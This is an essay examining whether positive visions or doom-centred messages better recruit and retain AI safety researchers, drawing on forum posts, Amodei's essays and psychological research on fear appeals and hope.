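# Hope and fear in recruiting and keeping AI safety researchers

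## The claim that hope keeps researchers and doom drives them away

AI safety research is the study of how to prevent artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Technical researchers test models for dangerous abilities, try to work out what happens inside them, or look for training methods that make them pursue the goals their developers intend (the problem of alignment). Others work on regulation or run campaigns. Many people in the field came to it because they think advanced AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or another disaster from which humanity could never recover. They often state their p(doom), the probability they give to AI causing an existential catastrophe. This number is a personal judgement, and two people who both answer "20%" may have different dates and different catastrophes in mind.

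The AI safety field is small. A commenter on *Mental health challenges in the AI safety ecosystem*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cited a 2025 estimate of about 1,100 full-time jobs at organisations that describe themselves as working on AI safety. That count probably misses a few thousand people elsewhere. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a community that trains its own young researchers, funds them and publishes their work largely apart from academia. Much of the community's public discussion of morale takes place on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, and the Effective Altruism Forum, which serves a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good.

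People on these forums often complain that the field dwells too much on catastrophe for its own good. The field started out more hopeful. In *Positive visions for AI*, Rudolf and Florence trace the movement to a mailing list called SL4, where Eliezer Yudkowsky and others discussed an intelligence explosion and the colonisation of the universe, and hoped to bring them about. They write that these visions shrank partly because people with a very high p(doom) turned to the nearer task of avoiding extinction.

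### The claim and its four premises

Wehner (2025), in *Envision paradise in the face of catastrophe*, argues for bringing such visions back. He worries most about superintelligent AI, which he thinks could plausibly arrive within a decade. When a course on AI strategy assigned readings about better futures, they put him off at first because avoiding doom seemed more urgent and the scenarios looked unrealistic, but he later changed his mind. He writes that thinking about doom all day can be depressing, and that working towards an amazing future is a healthier motive that could make people more productive and help them avoid burnout. This is the last of his four reasons for imagining good futures (the others concern strategy, values and overlooked risks), and his only support for it is that he finds such work more fulfilling himself.

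A more prominent advocate is Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) describes what powerful AI could do for health, poverty and much else if all goes well, because he thinks people need something to fight for. He writes that fear motivates people, "but it's not enough: we need hope as well". In the sequel, *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) previewed in January, he adds that AI safety advocates had, oddly, failed to offer an inspiring vision like this. He also calls the belief in inevitable doom false and self-fulfilling, presumably because people who are sure of defeat stop doing the work that might prevent it.

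Amodei is writing more for the public and policymakers than for researchers, and as the head of an AI company he gains when people think well of AI. He acknowledges this problem, and says one of his reasons for talking mostly about risks is that companies sound like propagandists when they praise their own technology. Another reason he gives is that market forces will deliver many of the benefits anyway, whereas the risks depend on what people do. So he does not want the warnings to stop, and neither does Wehner, who tells readers who imagine only pleasant futures to look for what could go wrong.

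People with other worries have made the same appeal. In *Scientists Need a Positive Vision for AI*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) write about deepfakes, AI in warfare and the exploitation of data labellers, and observe that many researchers find it harder to be optimistic about AI.

In its strongest form, the claim is that people will do slow, difficult work for years if they think it can change the outcome. On this view, a researcher who hears every day, from colleagues and on forums, that AI will probably kill everyone gradually stops believing that the work can make a difference. The work then becomes miserable, and time off does not help because fatigue is not the cause. Some researchers give up and others leave. Students who meet the field through the same messages choose another career. Describing what success would look like gives all of them a reason to work on safety, and it can be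 done honestly because nobody knows how things will turn out.

That argument rests on four premises:

1. Doom-centred messages, whose main content is that AI will probably cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, lower people's belief that their work can help. (Psychologists study this belief under the name of efficacy.)
2. People who lose that belief are less likely to enter the field and less likely to stay in it.
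3. Positive visions, meaning concrete descriptions of a good future that safe advanced AI could make possible, make people more likely to enter and to stay.
4. Speakers can change the framing of their message without misstating the risk.

The first two premises explain why doom drives people away only if both are true. Positive visions might still attract people even if that explanation were wrong, since they can help without undoing any harm. The fourth premise is about honesty, and without it the other three would be an argument for misleading people.

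### The case for fear

Some people in the field think the public and its leaders are not nearly frightened enough. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told a conference in Berkeley that humanity is like a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, except that when the light goes on the creatures are real. Clark (2025), in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, warns of people who want to turn the light off and "go back to sleep", some of whom spend a lot of money persuading everyone that AI is just another tool. On this view, people who see the situation correctly feel afraid, and soothing that fear leaves them less able to act.

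PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems, gives a psychological version of the argument in *The difficult psychology of existential risk*. The group argues that people tend to assume life will go on as normal, even in the middle of a disaster, and that fiction has taught them to expect the hero to win. It adds that superintelligent AI doesn't trigger the instinctive fear that heights or sharp teeth do. If that is right, a cheerful message confirms what people already want to believe, and they relax. But the writer also reports feeling stressed and anxious, and says that stress can motivate or paralyse, which gives some support to the other side.

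The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation known for its very pessimistic forecasts, holds that blunt talk about extinction works. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Nate Soares describes asking for endorsements of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Of about seven national security professionals they approached, five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Soares acknowledges that most elected officials and most people who work in AI declined to comment. His anecdotes are about how prominent outsiders receive a warning, and don't show how years of such warnings affect a researcher.

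*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a 2025 paper, reaches the opposite conclusion about people outside the field. It argues that people react badly when told of existential risk, partly because they avoid reminders of their own death, and that campaigners may do better with other messages. But the paper is about public support for regulation, and people who have already given up another career to work on AI safety have presumably overcome that avoidance.

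The argument for fear most relevant to researchers is that it brought many of them into the field. A commenter on *Mental health challenges in the AI safety ecosystem* argued that high stakes and a shortage of people persuade newcomers that the work is unusually important, so they change careers and work hard, but the same stakes also make them anxious. If so, fear and commitment have a common cause, and a recruiter who played down the stakes might attract fewer people, though calmer ones.

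### A framing and the belief behind it

A framing is a choice of what to stress and in what tone, while the factual claims stay the same. How likely a speaker thinks catastrophe is, and whether they think anything can prevent it, are beliefs. People in this debate often confuse framing with belief, as in the arguments over MIRI's 2022 "Death with Dignity" post, where readers had to deal with both a grim forecast and a grim tone.

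People with grave beliefs can work contentedly. *Freaking out about x-risk doesn't help*, by an organiser with PauseAI US, says that "we could all end up dead" and that there may be nothing anyone could have done. The organiser still recommends living a good life in the meantime, says that one can feel okay against great odds, and plans for three to six years of steady campaigning. This is one campaigner's testimony, and it includes no p(doom) figure, but it is enough to refute the idea that a bleak outlook must produce misery. Hope, as psychologists use the word, does not require thinking success likely. *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a LessWrong post, similarly invites readers to handle the feeling of doom differently without ignoring the real problem.

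In *Two reasons we might be closer to solving alignment*, Woods and Ace offer a less gloomy way to see the fact that nobody has solved alignment. They point out that the field is small and has only just started, so it would be surprising if anyone had. This framing leaves the problem unsolved, but it gives readers a reason to think that more people and more time could make a difference.

Amodei's hopefulness rests partly on a forecast. He writes that the odds are good if people act decisively and carefully. A researcher who thinks the odds are terrible cannot honestly repeat that, even if it would be good for morale. Soares says in a footnote that the cowardice he objects to is about what people say, not their tone. A talk that described a future worth working for would be consistent with his advice if it also stated the danger of extinction plainly, but not if it left extinction out. There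 is less disagreement here than the slogans suggest. But a speaker who spends forty minutes on cures for disease and one on the chance that everybody dies can mislead an audience without saying anything false.

### Recruiting people and keeping them

A message that brings people in may also wear them out. The organiser from PauseAI US describes acquaintances who repeatedly tell themselves that they only have to keep going for three years, and then they will either succeed or die. This urgency evidently got them to act, but it also leaves some of them so exhausted that, in the organiser's account, they start to see an upside to dying. The message is a success if judged by the number of recruits, but might not be if judged four years later. A positive vision could instead help people who already do the work but fail to convince a student that the work needs doing.

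The Batch's *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm* argues that worry about extinction scares young people away from AI as a whole, not AI safety in particular. If a student who drops machine learning out of fear would later have moved into safety research, AI safety loses her too. But the same fear might have sent her classmate straight into the field.

### Burnout, despair and attrition

Burnout is lasting work-related exhaustion, detachment and a sense of ineffectiveness. Despair is losing all belief that one's goal can be reached. In *6 non-obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety*, Igor Ivanov, a psychotherapist who works with people in the field, describes a client with burnout but not despair, with identifying details changed. The man works harder than he ever has, neglects everything else, burns out, and then becomes depressed because he can no longer work on AI safety.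 He still wants to do the work, so an inspiring picture of the future would do little for him and might even make him work harder. A rested and healthy researcher could also despair without burning out, concluding over a few months that nothing she does can affect the outcome and making only a token effort from then on.

Attrition means people leaving AI safety work for any reason, and many of those reasons have nothing to do with either condition. Another of Ivanov's cases, whom he calls Ezra, is a recent graduate who did research on transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's language models. Ezra is so intimidated by the talent and education of people at the big AI laboratories and safety organisations that he can hardly bring himself to try. After a while he applies to several organisations, and all of them reject him. He loses heart, and he has bills to pay. If Ezra takes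 a job elsewhere, a tally of departures will include him, even though he left for lack of a job offer.

Not every departure is a mistake. Someone who soberly judges that their project will not help, and moves to work that will, has responded sensibly to the evidence. A hopeful message that kept them on the original project would have done harm.

### What evidence would bear on each premise

An experiment is the natural way to test whether doom-centred messages lower people's belief in their own usefulness. Researchers could randomly assign readers to one of two texts that make the same factual claims but frame them differently, then ask how much they think their efforts would help. A survey finding that researchers who read more gloomy posts are gloomier would be weak evidence, since gloomy people may seek such posts out. Even a good experiment would have limits, because volunteers from the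 general public may not respond like people who have chosen this career, and reading a text for ten minutes is different from spending years in a community.

To find out whether losing hope makes researchers leave, someone would have to survey the same people repeatedly and record who left and why. The surveys would also need to show whether hopelessness or depression came first, because each causes the other as readily. If someone feels hopeless about most other plans too, a post about AI is probably not the cause. One commenter under *Mental health challenges in the AI safety ecosystem* suspects that much of the distress comes from long hours, status competition and career uncertainty, and that people in the field find it flattering to blame the importance of their work. Another replies that AI safety is better funded than academia and should be less stressful in these ways. A third answers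 that short fellowships and scarce permanent jobs make the two fields very similar. Data on people in equally insecure jobs who do not think about extinction would help settle the question.

The most direct test of positive visions would be for a training programme to send people one of three advertisements at random: a hopeful one, a frightening one, or a plain description of useful work that needs doing. The programme would count the applications and check two years later who was still in the field. The plain version matters because a hopeful vision might work better than fear but no better than a clear job description. Researchers' own accounts of what moved them are easier to collect, but they come mostly from people who stayed, and people are not always right about their own motives.

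An experiment could partly test whether a speaker can change the framing without misstating the risk. If readers of a hopeful text come away with a much lower p(doom) than readers of a grim text that makes the same claims, the worry about complacency is justified. The answer also depends on what a recruiter owes an applicant. A recruiter who privately puts p(doom) at 80% but describes only the diseases AI could cure is withholding a fact that the applicant would want before changing careers.

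## How fear appeals work and when they fail

A fear appeal is a message that describes a threat in order to get people to act against it. Anti-smoking campaigns often use them. A speaker who tells an audience that AI will probably kill everyone is also making a fear appeal, if the speaker wants the audience to do something about it. Psychologists have tested fear appeals in experiments for more than sixty years, mostly on health topics and mostly with students or members of the public.

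Some early experiments found that people complied more as the message got scarier, while others found that very scary messages backfired or did worse than moderate ones. Kim Witte, a communication researcher, proposed the extended parallel process model in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992) to explain both results. The model provides the clearest psychological argument against doom messaging in the AI safety debate, because it predicts when fear will stop people from acting.

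### The extended parallel process model

In *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, Witte (1995) describes two appraisals that people make when they hear a warning. They first appraise the threat, judging its severity (how bad the harm would be) and their susceptibility (how likely it is to happen to them). If the threat seems trivial or irrelevant, they skip the second appraisal and do nothing. In 1988 the US authorities urged 80 million households to test for radon, a radioactive gas that causes lung cancer. The tests were cheap and simple, but hardly anyone responded, because people underestimated how dangerous radon was and thought their own homes had less of it than average.

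If the threat seems serious, the person becomes afraid and judges efficacy, which also has two parts. Response efficacy is the belief that the recommended action would reduce the threat. Self-efficacy is the belief that one can carry it out. A smoker may be certain both that quitting would save his lungs and that he can't quit.

When both beliefs are strong, people try to control the danger. They think "I'm at risk of skin cancer, but sunscreen works and I can use it", and they buy sunscreen. When efficacy is low, they try to control their fear instead. They avoid the subject, deny the risk or resent the message as manipulation, which makes them feel better without reducing the danger. Witte argues that controlling fear gets in the way of controlling danger. For example, someone who is denying the threat of AIDS is not asking a partner to use a condom.

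Perceived threat determines how strongly people react, and perceived efficacy determines whether they act on the threat or avoid thinking about it. If the message doesn't mention efficacy, people judge efficacy from past experience and existing beliefs.

Witte calls the point where perceived threat overtakes perceived efficacy the critical point. Before that point people try to control the danger, and after it they try to control their fear. Someone whose perceived efficacy is very high never reaches the critical point, so more fear always leads to more action. Someone whose perceived efficacy is very low reaches it at once. For people in between, fear helps until the threat suddenly seems insurmountable and they give up. This is how the model explains both sets of early results. Perceived threat and perceived efficacy have no common unit, and listeners compare them subjectively, so nobody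 could calculate a researcher's critical point from her p(doom).

The model also implies that reassurance can be the wrong response to a frightened audience. After the Chernobyl accident, European officials told people their own countries' reactors were safe. In a poll near two French nuclear power stations, only 11% wanted information about the risk of an accident. 40% wanted to know how the public would be protected if one happened, and 43% asked about preventing accidents and the effects of radioactivity. Officials were trying to lower the perceived threat when most respondents wanted to know what could be done.

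One of Witte's examples shows a weakness in the model. She counts angry protests by people who live beside a reactor as a way of controlling fear. But protest can get a reactor closed, and political action may be the most sensible way to control a danger that no individual can remove alone. Similarly, a PauseAI member who joins a demonstration might be controlling the danger or only their own fear, and the model has no clear rule for telling which.

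### The same warning to a student and an engineer

Suppose two people read, and believe, that companies may build superintelligent AI within ten years and that it will then probably kill everyone. One is a student at a university where nobody works on AI. Three fellowships have turned him down, and he can't afford to move. The other is an engineer who has trained models for five years. A safety group has offered her a paid six-month project to build a test for hidden dangerous abilities, and a developer has agreed to run the test before its next release.

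| Appraisal | Student | Engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Very high: everyone dies | Very high: everyone dies |
| Susceptibility | High: he expects to be alive when it happens | High: so does she |
| Response efficacy | Low: he has heard of no action that would help | Fairly high: the test could stop a dangerous release |
| Self-efficacy | Low: he has no supervisor, job or money | High: she already has the skills |
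| Predicted reaction | Controls his fear | Controls the danger |

The threat is the same for both, so the model predicts equally strong reactions of different kinds. For the student, the threat exceeds efficacy, so he stops reading about AI, decides the forecasters are cranks, or suspects them of scaring people to raise money. The engineer's efficacy exceeds the threat, so she takes the project. A more frightening warning would make the student avoid the subject more, and would strengthen the engineer's commitment as long as she stayed below her critical point.

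She could still cross it if her new colleagues persuaded her that developers will release dangerous AI models whatever the tests find. She could do the project as well as before, so her self-efficacy would be intact, but her response efficacy would fall sharply. The fear-appeal model would then make the same prediction for her as for the student. Critics of doom-centred messages have this mechanism in mind when they worry about people who are already in the field.

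A funded place with a supervisor would change the student's prediction even if the warning stayed as grim, so he does not need a gentler one. Telling him that AI safety jobs are easy to get would also raise his self-efficacy, but it would be false, and he would find that out from his next rejection.

Witte's model fits people who never join the field better than it fits unhappy researchers. It predicts that frightened people with low efficacy will stop thinking about the threat, but people in the field who complain about doom typically can't stop thinking about it. Their distress may still come from low efficacy, but it isn't the avoidance the model describes.

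### What the meta-analyses found

Meta-analyses pool the results of many experiments and often report d, the difference between the average scores of two groups divided by the standard deviation. If a frightening message has a d of 0.3, the average person who saw it scored higher than about 62% of the people in the comparison group.

Witte and Allen (2000), in *A meta-analysis of fear appeals*, found that strong fear appeals persuade people more than weak ones, and that behaviour changes most when a strong fear appeal comes with a high-efficacy message. Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, thought that flawed methods had confused the debate, so they accepted only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured behaviour. Only six qualified. Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, used much broader criteria, including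 any experiment that compared a more frightening message with a less frightening one or with none. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, excluded attitudes and separated self-efficacy from response efficacy, which most earlier work had combined.

| Meta-analysis | Evidence | Outcomes | Effect sizes (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witte and Allen | 8 to 24 studies per figure | Attitudes, intentions and behaviour, separately | Response efficacy statements: 0.28, 0.34 and 0.26. Self-efficacy statements: 0.23, 0.35 and 0.25 |
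| Peters and colleagues | 6 studies | Behaviour | Threat when efficacy is high: 0.31. Efficacy when threat is high: 0.71 |
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | 248 samples, 27,372 people | Attitudes, intentions and behaviour, combined | Overall: 0.29. With an efficacy statement: 0.43. Without one: 0.21 |
| Bigsby and Albarracín | 158 comparisons, 19,736 people | Intentions and behaviour, combined | Overall: 0.31. With response efficacy information: 0.35. Without it: 0.18 |

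Bigsby and Albarracín converted the figures for Witte and Allen from correlations. The overall results of the two largest analyses agree closely, but the analyses are not independent, because Albarracín worked on both and the later one reuses about half of the earlier one's samples.

Bigsby and Albarracín found that a fear appeal is more effective when it tells people the recommended action works, but that telling them they can do it makes no difference (the effect size was 0.29 with this information and 0.31 without). If that held for AI safety, recruiters should explain why the research helps and spend less time encouraging people. But most of these experiments recommended things like using a condom or getting a vaccine, which people mostly know they can do. Getting a research job is much harder, so encouragement or training could matter more. The evidence that encouragement makes no difference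 is also thin, because only one of the experiments they reviewed varied the two messages independently.

Past a certain level of fear, making a message more frightening stops helping. Tannenbaum and colleagues compared the highest and middle levels of fear in 21 samples that had at least three levels. The difference was −0.05 (95% confidence interval −0.34 to 0.24). More fear probably adds nothing for a researcher who already thinks AI may well kill everyone.

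### Does fear without efficacy backfire?

Witte's model predicts that a frightening message can leave people with low efficacy less likely to act than if they had never seen it. Peters and colleagues therefore advise campaigners to use threats only after a pilot study shows that their message raises efficacy. Tannenbaum and colleagues disagree, because fear appeals without an efficacy statement still had a positive average effect in their data, and they found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired.

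Part of the disagreement is about what counts as low efficacy. A poster about car crashes doesn't need to include a statement that seat belts work, because drivers already know it. The 154 samples without an efficacy statement must have included many people who felt perfectly able to protect themselves, so a positive average for those samples is weak evidence of how fear appeals affect people who feel helpless.

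Messages that undermine efficacy are a better test of whether fear appeals backfire. Bigsby and Albarracín found 17 comparisons in which the frightening message cast doubt on the recommended action, for instance by warning that people can catch HIV even when they use a condom. The average effect was still positive, at 0.23. In ten comparisons, eight of them also among those 17, the message described the action as difficult. The average effect in those ten was 0.09, which was not reliably different from zero. These results count against a general tendency to backfire, but a warning that condoms sometimes fail is mild compared with a claim that nobody can prevent the end of the world.

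The meta-analyses also measure different outcomes. Peters and colleagues looked only at behaviour, while Tannenbaum and colleagues' main figure averages behaviour with attitudes and intentions, which are easier to change. In Tannenbaum and colleagues' data, messages that stressed only the severity of a threat improved attitudes and intentions but had no reliable effect on behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviews 54 articles and finds that frightening messages generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one study measured behaviour, and in that study adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus made no difference to how many people got vaccinated.

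The last reason is that six experiments are too few to distinguish no effect from a modest harmful one. Researchers also disagree on how to describe the result. Tannenbaum and colleagues say Peters and colleagues found negative effects, while Bigsby and Albarracín cite a null average effect on behaviour. Peters and colleagues claim in their abstract only that threat had an effect when efficacy was high.

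A fear appeal can also have a positive average effect while some people react badly. Witte and Allen found that fear appeals produce defensive avoidance as well as action. If a lecture leads thirty people to start looking for AI safety jobs and ten to resolve never to think about AI again, its average effect is positive despite the ten people it drove away.

On this evidence, fear without efficacy usually has less effect than fear with it, and nobody has shown that it reliably does harm. The dispute continues. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, a 2018 article by Kok and colleagues, which concluded that fear appeals work only in very rare cases, drew seven published replies.

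*From Catastrophic to Concrete* blamed mentions of death for bad reactions to warnings about AI. In Tannenbaum and colleagues' data, frightening messages that mentioned death had a smaller average effect on the same day (0.16) than those that did not (0.34), although the confidence intervals overlapped slightly. After more than two weeks, the effect of messages that mentioned death was 0.35. Tannenbaum and colleagues also tested several predictions from terror management theory, which concerns how people defend themselves against thoughts of their own death, and found no support for any of them. Mentioning death may therefore weaken the immediate response a little, but on average people still moved in the direction the message recommended.

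### Gain and loss framing

People often confuse fear appeals with loss framing. A loss-framed message describes what people lose by not acting, while a gain-framed message presents the same consequence as what they gain by acting. "Without sunscreen you are more likely to get skin cancer" and "With sunscreen you are less likely to get skin cancer" contain the same information, and neither is very frightening. Whether a message is a fear appeal depends on how threatening its content is, so a fear appeal could show photographs of tumours and still end on a gain frame.

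The research literature doesn't clearly separate fear appeals from loss-framed messages. *How can we better frame COVID-19 public health messages?* uses the terms as synonyms, and Tannenbaum and colleagues describe fear appeals as loss-framed because they stress bad consequences. The COVID-19 article reports a meta-analysis of 93 studies with 21,656 participants, which found gain-framed messages more persuasive than loss-framed ones at encouraging disease prevention. With that many participants, a difference of a few hundredths of a standard deviation could be statistically significant, so the result doesn't show that gain framing works much better.

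Some psychologists expect messages about losses to be more persuasive when the recommended action is itself a gamble, such as a cancer screening that may bring terrible news. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested a version of this idea and found that fear appeals worked about equally well for getting people to detect disease (effect size 0.35) and to prevent it (0.27).

The meta-analysis on gain framing doesn't really support the case for positive visions of AI, because the framing studies compared two descriptions of the same consequence, while a positive vision introduces new ones. A gain-framed appeal for AI safety would be "If more people work on this, humanity is more likely to survive". The loss-framed version would be "If fewer people work on this, humanity is more likely to die out". A positive vision might add a cure for Alzheimer's disease, which neither appeal mentions.

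### From a vaccination to a career

Most of these experiments asked people to do something quick or easy. Even among health behaviours, fear appeals had about twice the effect when they recommended something people do once, such as getting vaccinated (0.43), as when they recommended something people must keep doing, such as exercising (0.21). Tannenbaum and colleagues caution that the two groups of studies may differ in other ways. Still, a career in AI safety research is more like the ongoing behaviours, because it requires thousands of days of work after someone accepts a job.

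Of the 244 samples that Tannenbaum and colleagues sorted by delay, 194 had their outcomes measured within a day of the fear appeal and only 27 after more than two weeks. A same-day effect is useful to someone who wants students to fill in an application form before they leave the room, but it is poor evidence about who will still be working on alignment three years later.

Fear appeals worked about as well for people who had already started doing what the message recommended (0.34) as for people who had not (0.30). Only 30 samples were of people who had already started, and they included women who already examined their breasts for lumps and patients in alcohol rehabilitation, so this is weak evidence against the idea that fear helps recruit people but motivates them less once they have joined.

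People in AI safety also hear the same warning repeatedly. *No significant association of repeated messages with changes in health compliance* reports this result from a test of Witte's model during the COVID-19 pandemic. One explanation it offers is that perceived threat works as a threshold: once people consider a danger serious enough to act on, further changes in how threatened they feel no longer affect what they intend to do. If so, another grim forecast may neither raise nor lower a researcher's motivation. A pandemic is a better comparison than a flipchart because it lasts for years, but handwashing, unlike AI safety research, is a simple task whose purpose everybody understands.

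AI risk is also a collective danger. A person who uses sunscreen protects her own skin, whereas one researcher changes everybody's risk by a tiny amount that she will never be able to measure. Fear appeals seem to work less well for problems of this kind. Bigsby and Albarracín found an effect of only 0.06 for messages about the environment and society, against 0.55 for cancer. Tannenbaum and colleagues' figure for the environment and society was higher, at 0.24, and both estimates rest on about a dozen samples. (Studies of climate messages, a closer parallel to AI, come later.)

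The biggest difference between health campaigns and AI safety recruiting is how strong a claim a speaker can honestly make about response efficacy. One of the messages in Bigsby and Albarracín's collection called a vaccine the single most effective way to prevent tetanus, and doctors have good evidence for that. Nobody knows which alignment research will matter, or whether any of it will. A recruiter can truthfully make much weaker efficacy claims, such as that a particular test found a dangerous fault in a model before release, or that the field is small enough for one more person to make a noticeable difference.

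Fear appeals also wear off. Someone who has had a vaccine can stop wondering whether it was worth the trouble, but a researcher has to ask herself every year whether her work is helping, and she usually gets little feedback. A paper may get cited without making any system safer, and the absence of a catastrophe so far doesn't show whether the methods meant to prevent one work. She may join because a speaker convinced her that the work would help, but by her third year she will be relying on her own judgement of whether it does.

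## What hope is and what a positive vision can add

Most psychologists and philosophers who study hope say that to hope for an outcome is to want it, think it possible and see some way to pursue it. A researcher who thinks AI will probably kill everyone can have this kind of hope without changing her forecast. In everyday speech, a hopeful person is someone who expects things to go well, and the only honest way to give her that kind of hope would be to show that her forecast is wrong. Hope as these scholars define it also differs from optimism, which is the belief that a good outcome is likely, and from wishful thinking, which is believing something because it would be nice if it were true.

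People can therefore have hope without optimism. A researcher who halves her p(doom) after reading an appealing description of life in 2050 is thinking wishfully, unless the description contained evidence about the risk.

### Goals, routes and agency

The best-known psychological account of hope comes from C. R. Snyder. In *The Will and the Ways* (1991), Snyder and colleagues describe hope as a way of thinking about goals. A hopeful person has a goal, can think of routes to it (pathways thinking), and feels able to start along those routes and keep going (agency thinking). Their questionnaire has four statements about pathways, such as "I can think of many ways to get out of a jam", and four about agency, such as "I energetically pursue my goals".

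Having several routes matters because some will turn out to be blocked. Suppose an alignment researcher relies entirely on reading a model's goals from its internal workings. If that method fails, she has nothing left to try. A colleague who can also test models for dangerous behaviour can switch to that.

In *Hope and Academic Success in College*, Snyder, Shorey and colleagues (2002) gave the questionnaire to 213 new students and followed them for six years. About 57% of the high scorers graduated, against about 40% of the low scorers, and the high scorers also got better grades than their entrance exams predicted. Few studies of hope last as long as a researcher might need to stay hopeful. But hope may not explain the difference, since students with money and supportive families may both score higher and graduate more often. The result also may not carry over to AI safety researchers, because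 nobody can tell them how to get to safe superintelligence the way a university tells its students exactly how to get a degree.

Routes may also matter less to the feeling of hope than Snyder thought. *Re-examining hope* (Tong, Fredrickson and colleagues, 2010) found that agency thinking, but not pathways thinking, predicted how hopeful people said they were. People can apparently feel hopeful about a goal that seems attainable in general, even if they can't think of a way to attain it themselves. A researcher may similarly hope for safe AI because she expects somebody to find a method. This could keep her cheerful without helping her decide what to work on.

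### Hoping against long odds

Thomas Aquinas defined hope as concerning a future good that is difficult but possible to attain. Modern philosophers often start with a simpler definition, that to hope is to want an outcome and to think it neither certain nor impossible. Adrienne Martin (2013), in *How We Hope*, argues that this definition is incomplete. She imagines two patients with advanced cancer, Alan and Bess, who join an early trial of a drug that has less than a 1% chance of helping them. Both want to be cured and both accept the figure. Alan joins mainly to help future patients, while Bess hopes to be the rare person the drug cures, and this hope keeps her going.

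On Martin's account, Alan and Bess differ in how they respond to the same probability of a cure. Bess treats a tiny chance as enough to justify thinking about a cure, looking forward to it and making some plans around it. She isn't deceiving herself, because she doesn't raise her estimate, and she can still write a will.

Two researchers who both put p(doom) at 90% could differ in the same way. One treats the remaining 10% as worth building a career around, and the other can't see the point. Neither has made a factual mistake, so a speaker who helped the second adopt the first's attitude would not have misled him. Martin's account explains how a speaker could change someone's hope without changing their forecast, but it doesn't show that a picture of a good future would have this effect.

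### The case for positive visions

The argument that visions motivate people predates the current debate. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, elteerkers and Skoglund point out that several early thinkers about existential risk, including Nick Bostrom, Anders Sandberg and David Pearce, were transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing. The post suggests that these thinkers cared about the risks because they saw how much humanity stood to lose. This is a guess from a few biographies, and both writers declare an interest, because elteerkers runs a programme on hopeful futures at the Foresight Institute, a technology non-profit, and Skoglund is her partner.

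The post quotes Sandberg as saying that "you have to be optimistic about the future to want to save it". But his reason is that the future could be very grand, which is a claim about how good it could be, not how likely that is. Someone could accept this reason and still expect the worst. The host of the Future of Life Institute's podcast *Existential Hope in 2019 and Beyond* (2018) made a similar conditional claim when she said the institute works on existential risks because it is confident that humanity can achieve an unimaginably great future if it overcomes them.

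The phrase "existential hope" also has a technical meaning. Toby Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt introduced it for the chance of an event that would greatly raise the expected value of the future. One of their examples is the origin of life. In their sense, existential hope is a probability, and a person could calculate it without feeling hopeful.

Eliezer Yudkowsky approached the subject by asking whether a perfect world would be boring. *Fun Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2002) listed questions such as whether people would ever run out of fun and whether they would need artificial danger to enjoy themselves. His *Fun Theory* essays of 2009 replaced that list and added that if no one can imagine a future where anyone would want to live, people may lose the motivation to work towards it. A summary of the idea, also called *Fun Theory*, cites George Orwell's complaint that writers could not describe a heaven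 that ordinary people actively wanted to be in, and responds that a good life needs challenge, learning and love as well as pleasure.

Yudkowsky suggested tentatively, without testing it, that people lose heart when every future looks dreary. This claim is narrower than the case for positive visions. Even if it is true, a reader who can already picture a future worth having may gain little from a more detailed picture. Many people want to survive for ordinary reasons that require no theory of utopia, such as seeing their children grow up.

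Rudolf and Florence describe a positive future in much more detail. They begin with AI agents that deal with tax forms and robots that clean toilets, go on to AI negotiators that might settle disputes between countries, and end with a world in which nobody has to work. As small-scale precedents for that world, they cite the Victorian upper class and the Burning Man festival. They argue that humanity needs a shared story about what it is aiming for. They also worry that attention to catastrophe can help cause it, and mention that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has credited Yudkowsky with getting him interested in AI. But this example doesn't show that warnings discourage safety researchers, because it is about a warning that drew someone into building AI.

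Rudolf and Florence call adversity one of the greatest sources of meaning, citing the D-Day landings, and concede that life in a good future will in a sense be shallower. Some researchers may want to take part in the struggle more than they want the leisure that would follow, and a description of that leisure won't motivate them much.

Neither Rudolf and Florence nor the post on very positive futures cites experiments on motivation. *Replacing Fear*, a series of posts on working from excitement instead of fear, states that it is based mostly on its author's experience and warns that some people should do the opposite of what it recommends.

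The best objections to positive visions come from elteerkers and Skoglund themselves. Visions may attract people who underestimate how hard the problem is, or who rush to build the technology. Visions may also make the danger seem less urgent, and people who expected paradise may lose heart after a setback. Survival is easier to rally around, because nearly everyone wants it, while people disagree about what a good future would contain. The post cites Holden Karnofsky's observation that descriptions of utopia tend to sound dull, uniform and alien. A vision that inspires one researcher may therefore describe a world that a colleague would hate.

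### How Amodei's emphasis changed

*Machines of Loving Grace* was partly an attempt to avoid these problems. Amodei thinks that talk of uploaded minds and space colonies puts most people off, so he wrote in detail, mainly about medicine, poverty and government. For example, he estimates that perhaps one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, drives more than half of all progress in biology. He argues that with many more talented researchers, such discoveries could come at least ten times as fast, and that AI could do those researchers' work by designing and running experiments.

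That route is detailed, but it leaves out the hardest part for a safety researcher, which is getting from today's AI to safe AI. Amodei set out to describe what happens if everything goes right, so he started with safe, powerful AI and explained how to get from there to cures.

His 2026 essays are mostly about that missing stretch. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January, Amodei calls for a "battle plan" and proposes defences against five kinds of risk. He says he is encouraged by the thousands of researchers working to understand and steer AI, and that there is now a good chance their efforts will produce results in time. This gives a researcher a reason to think her work might succeed, which a description of cured diseases does not. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, he complains that political institutions move too slowly.

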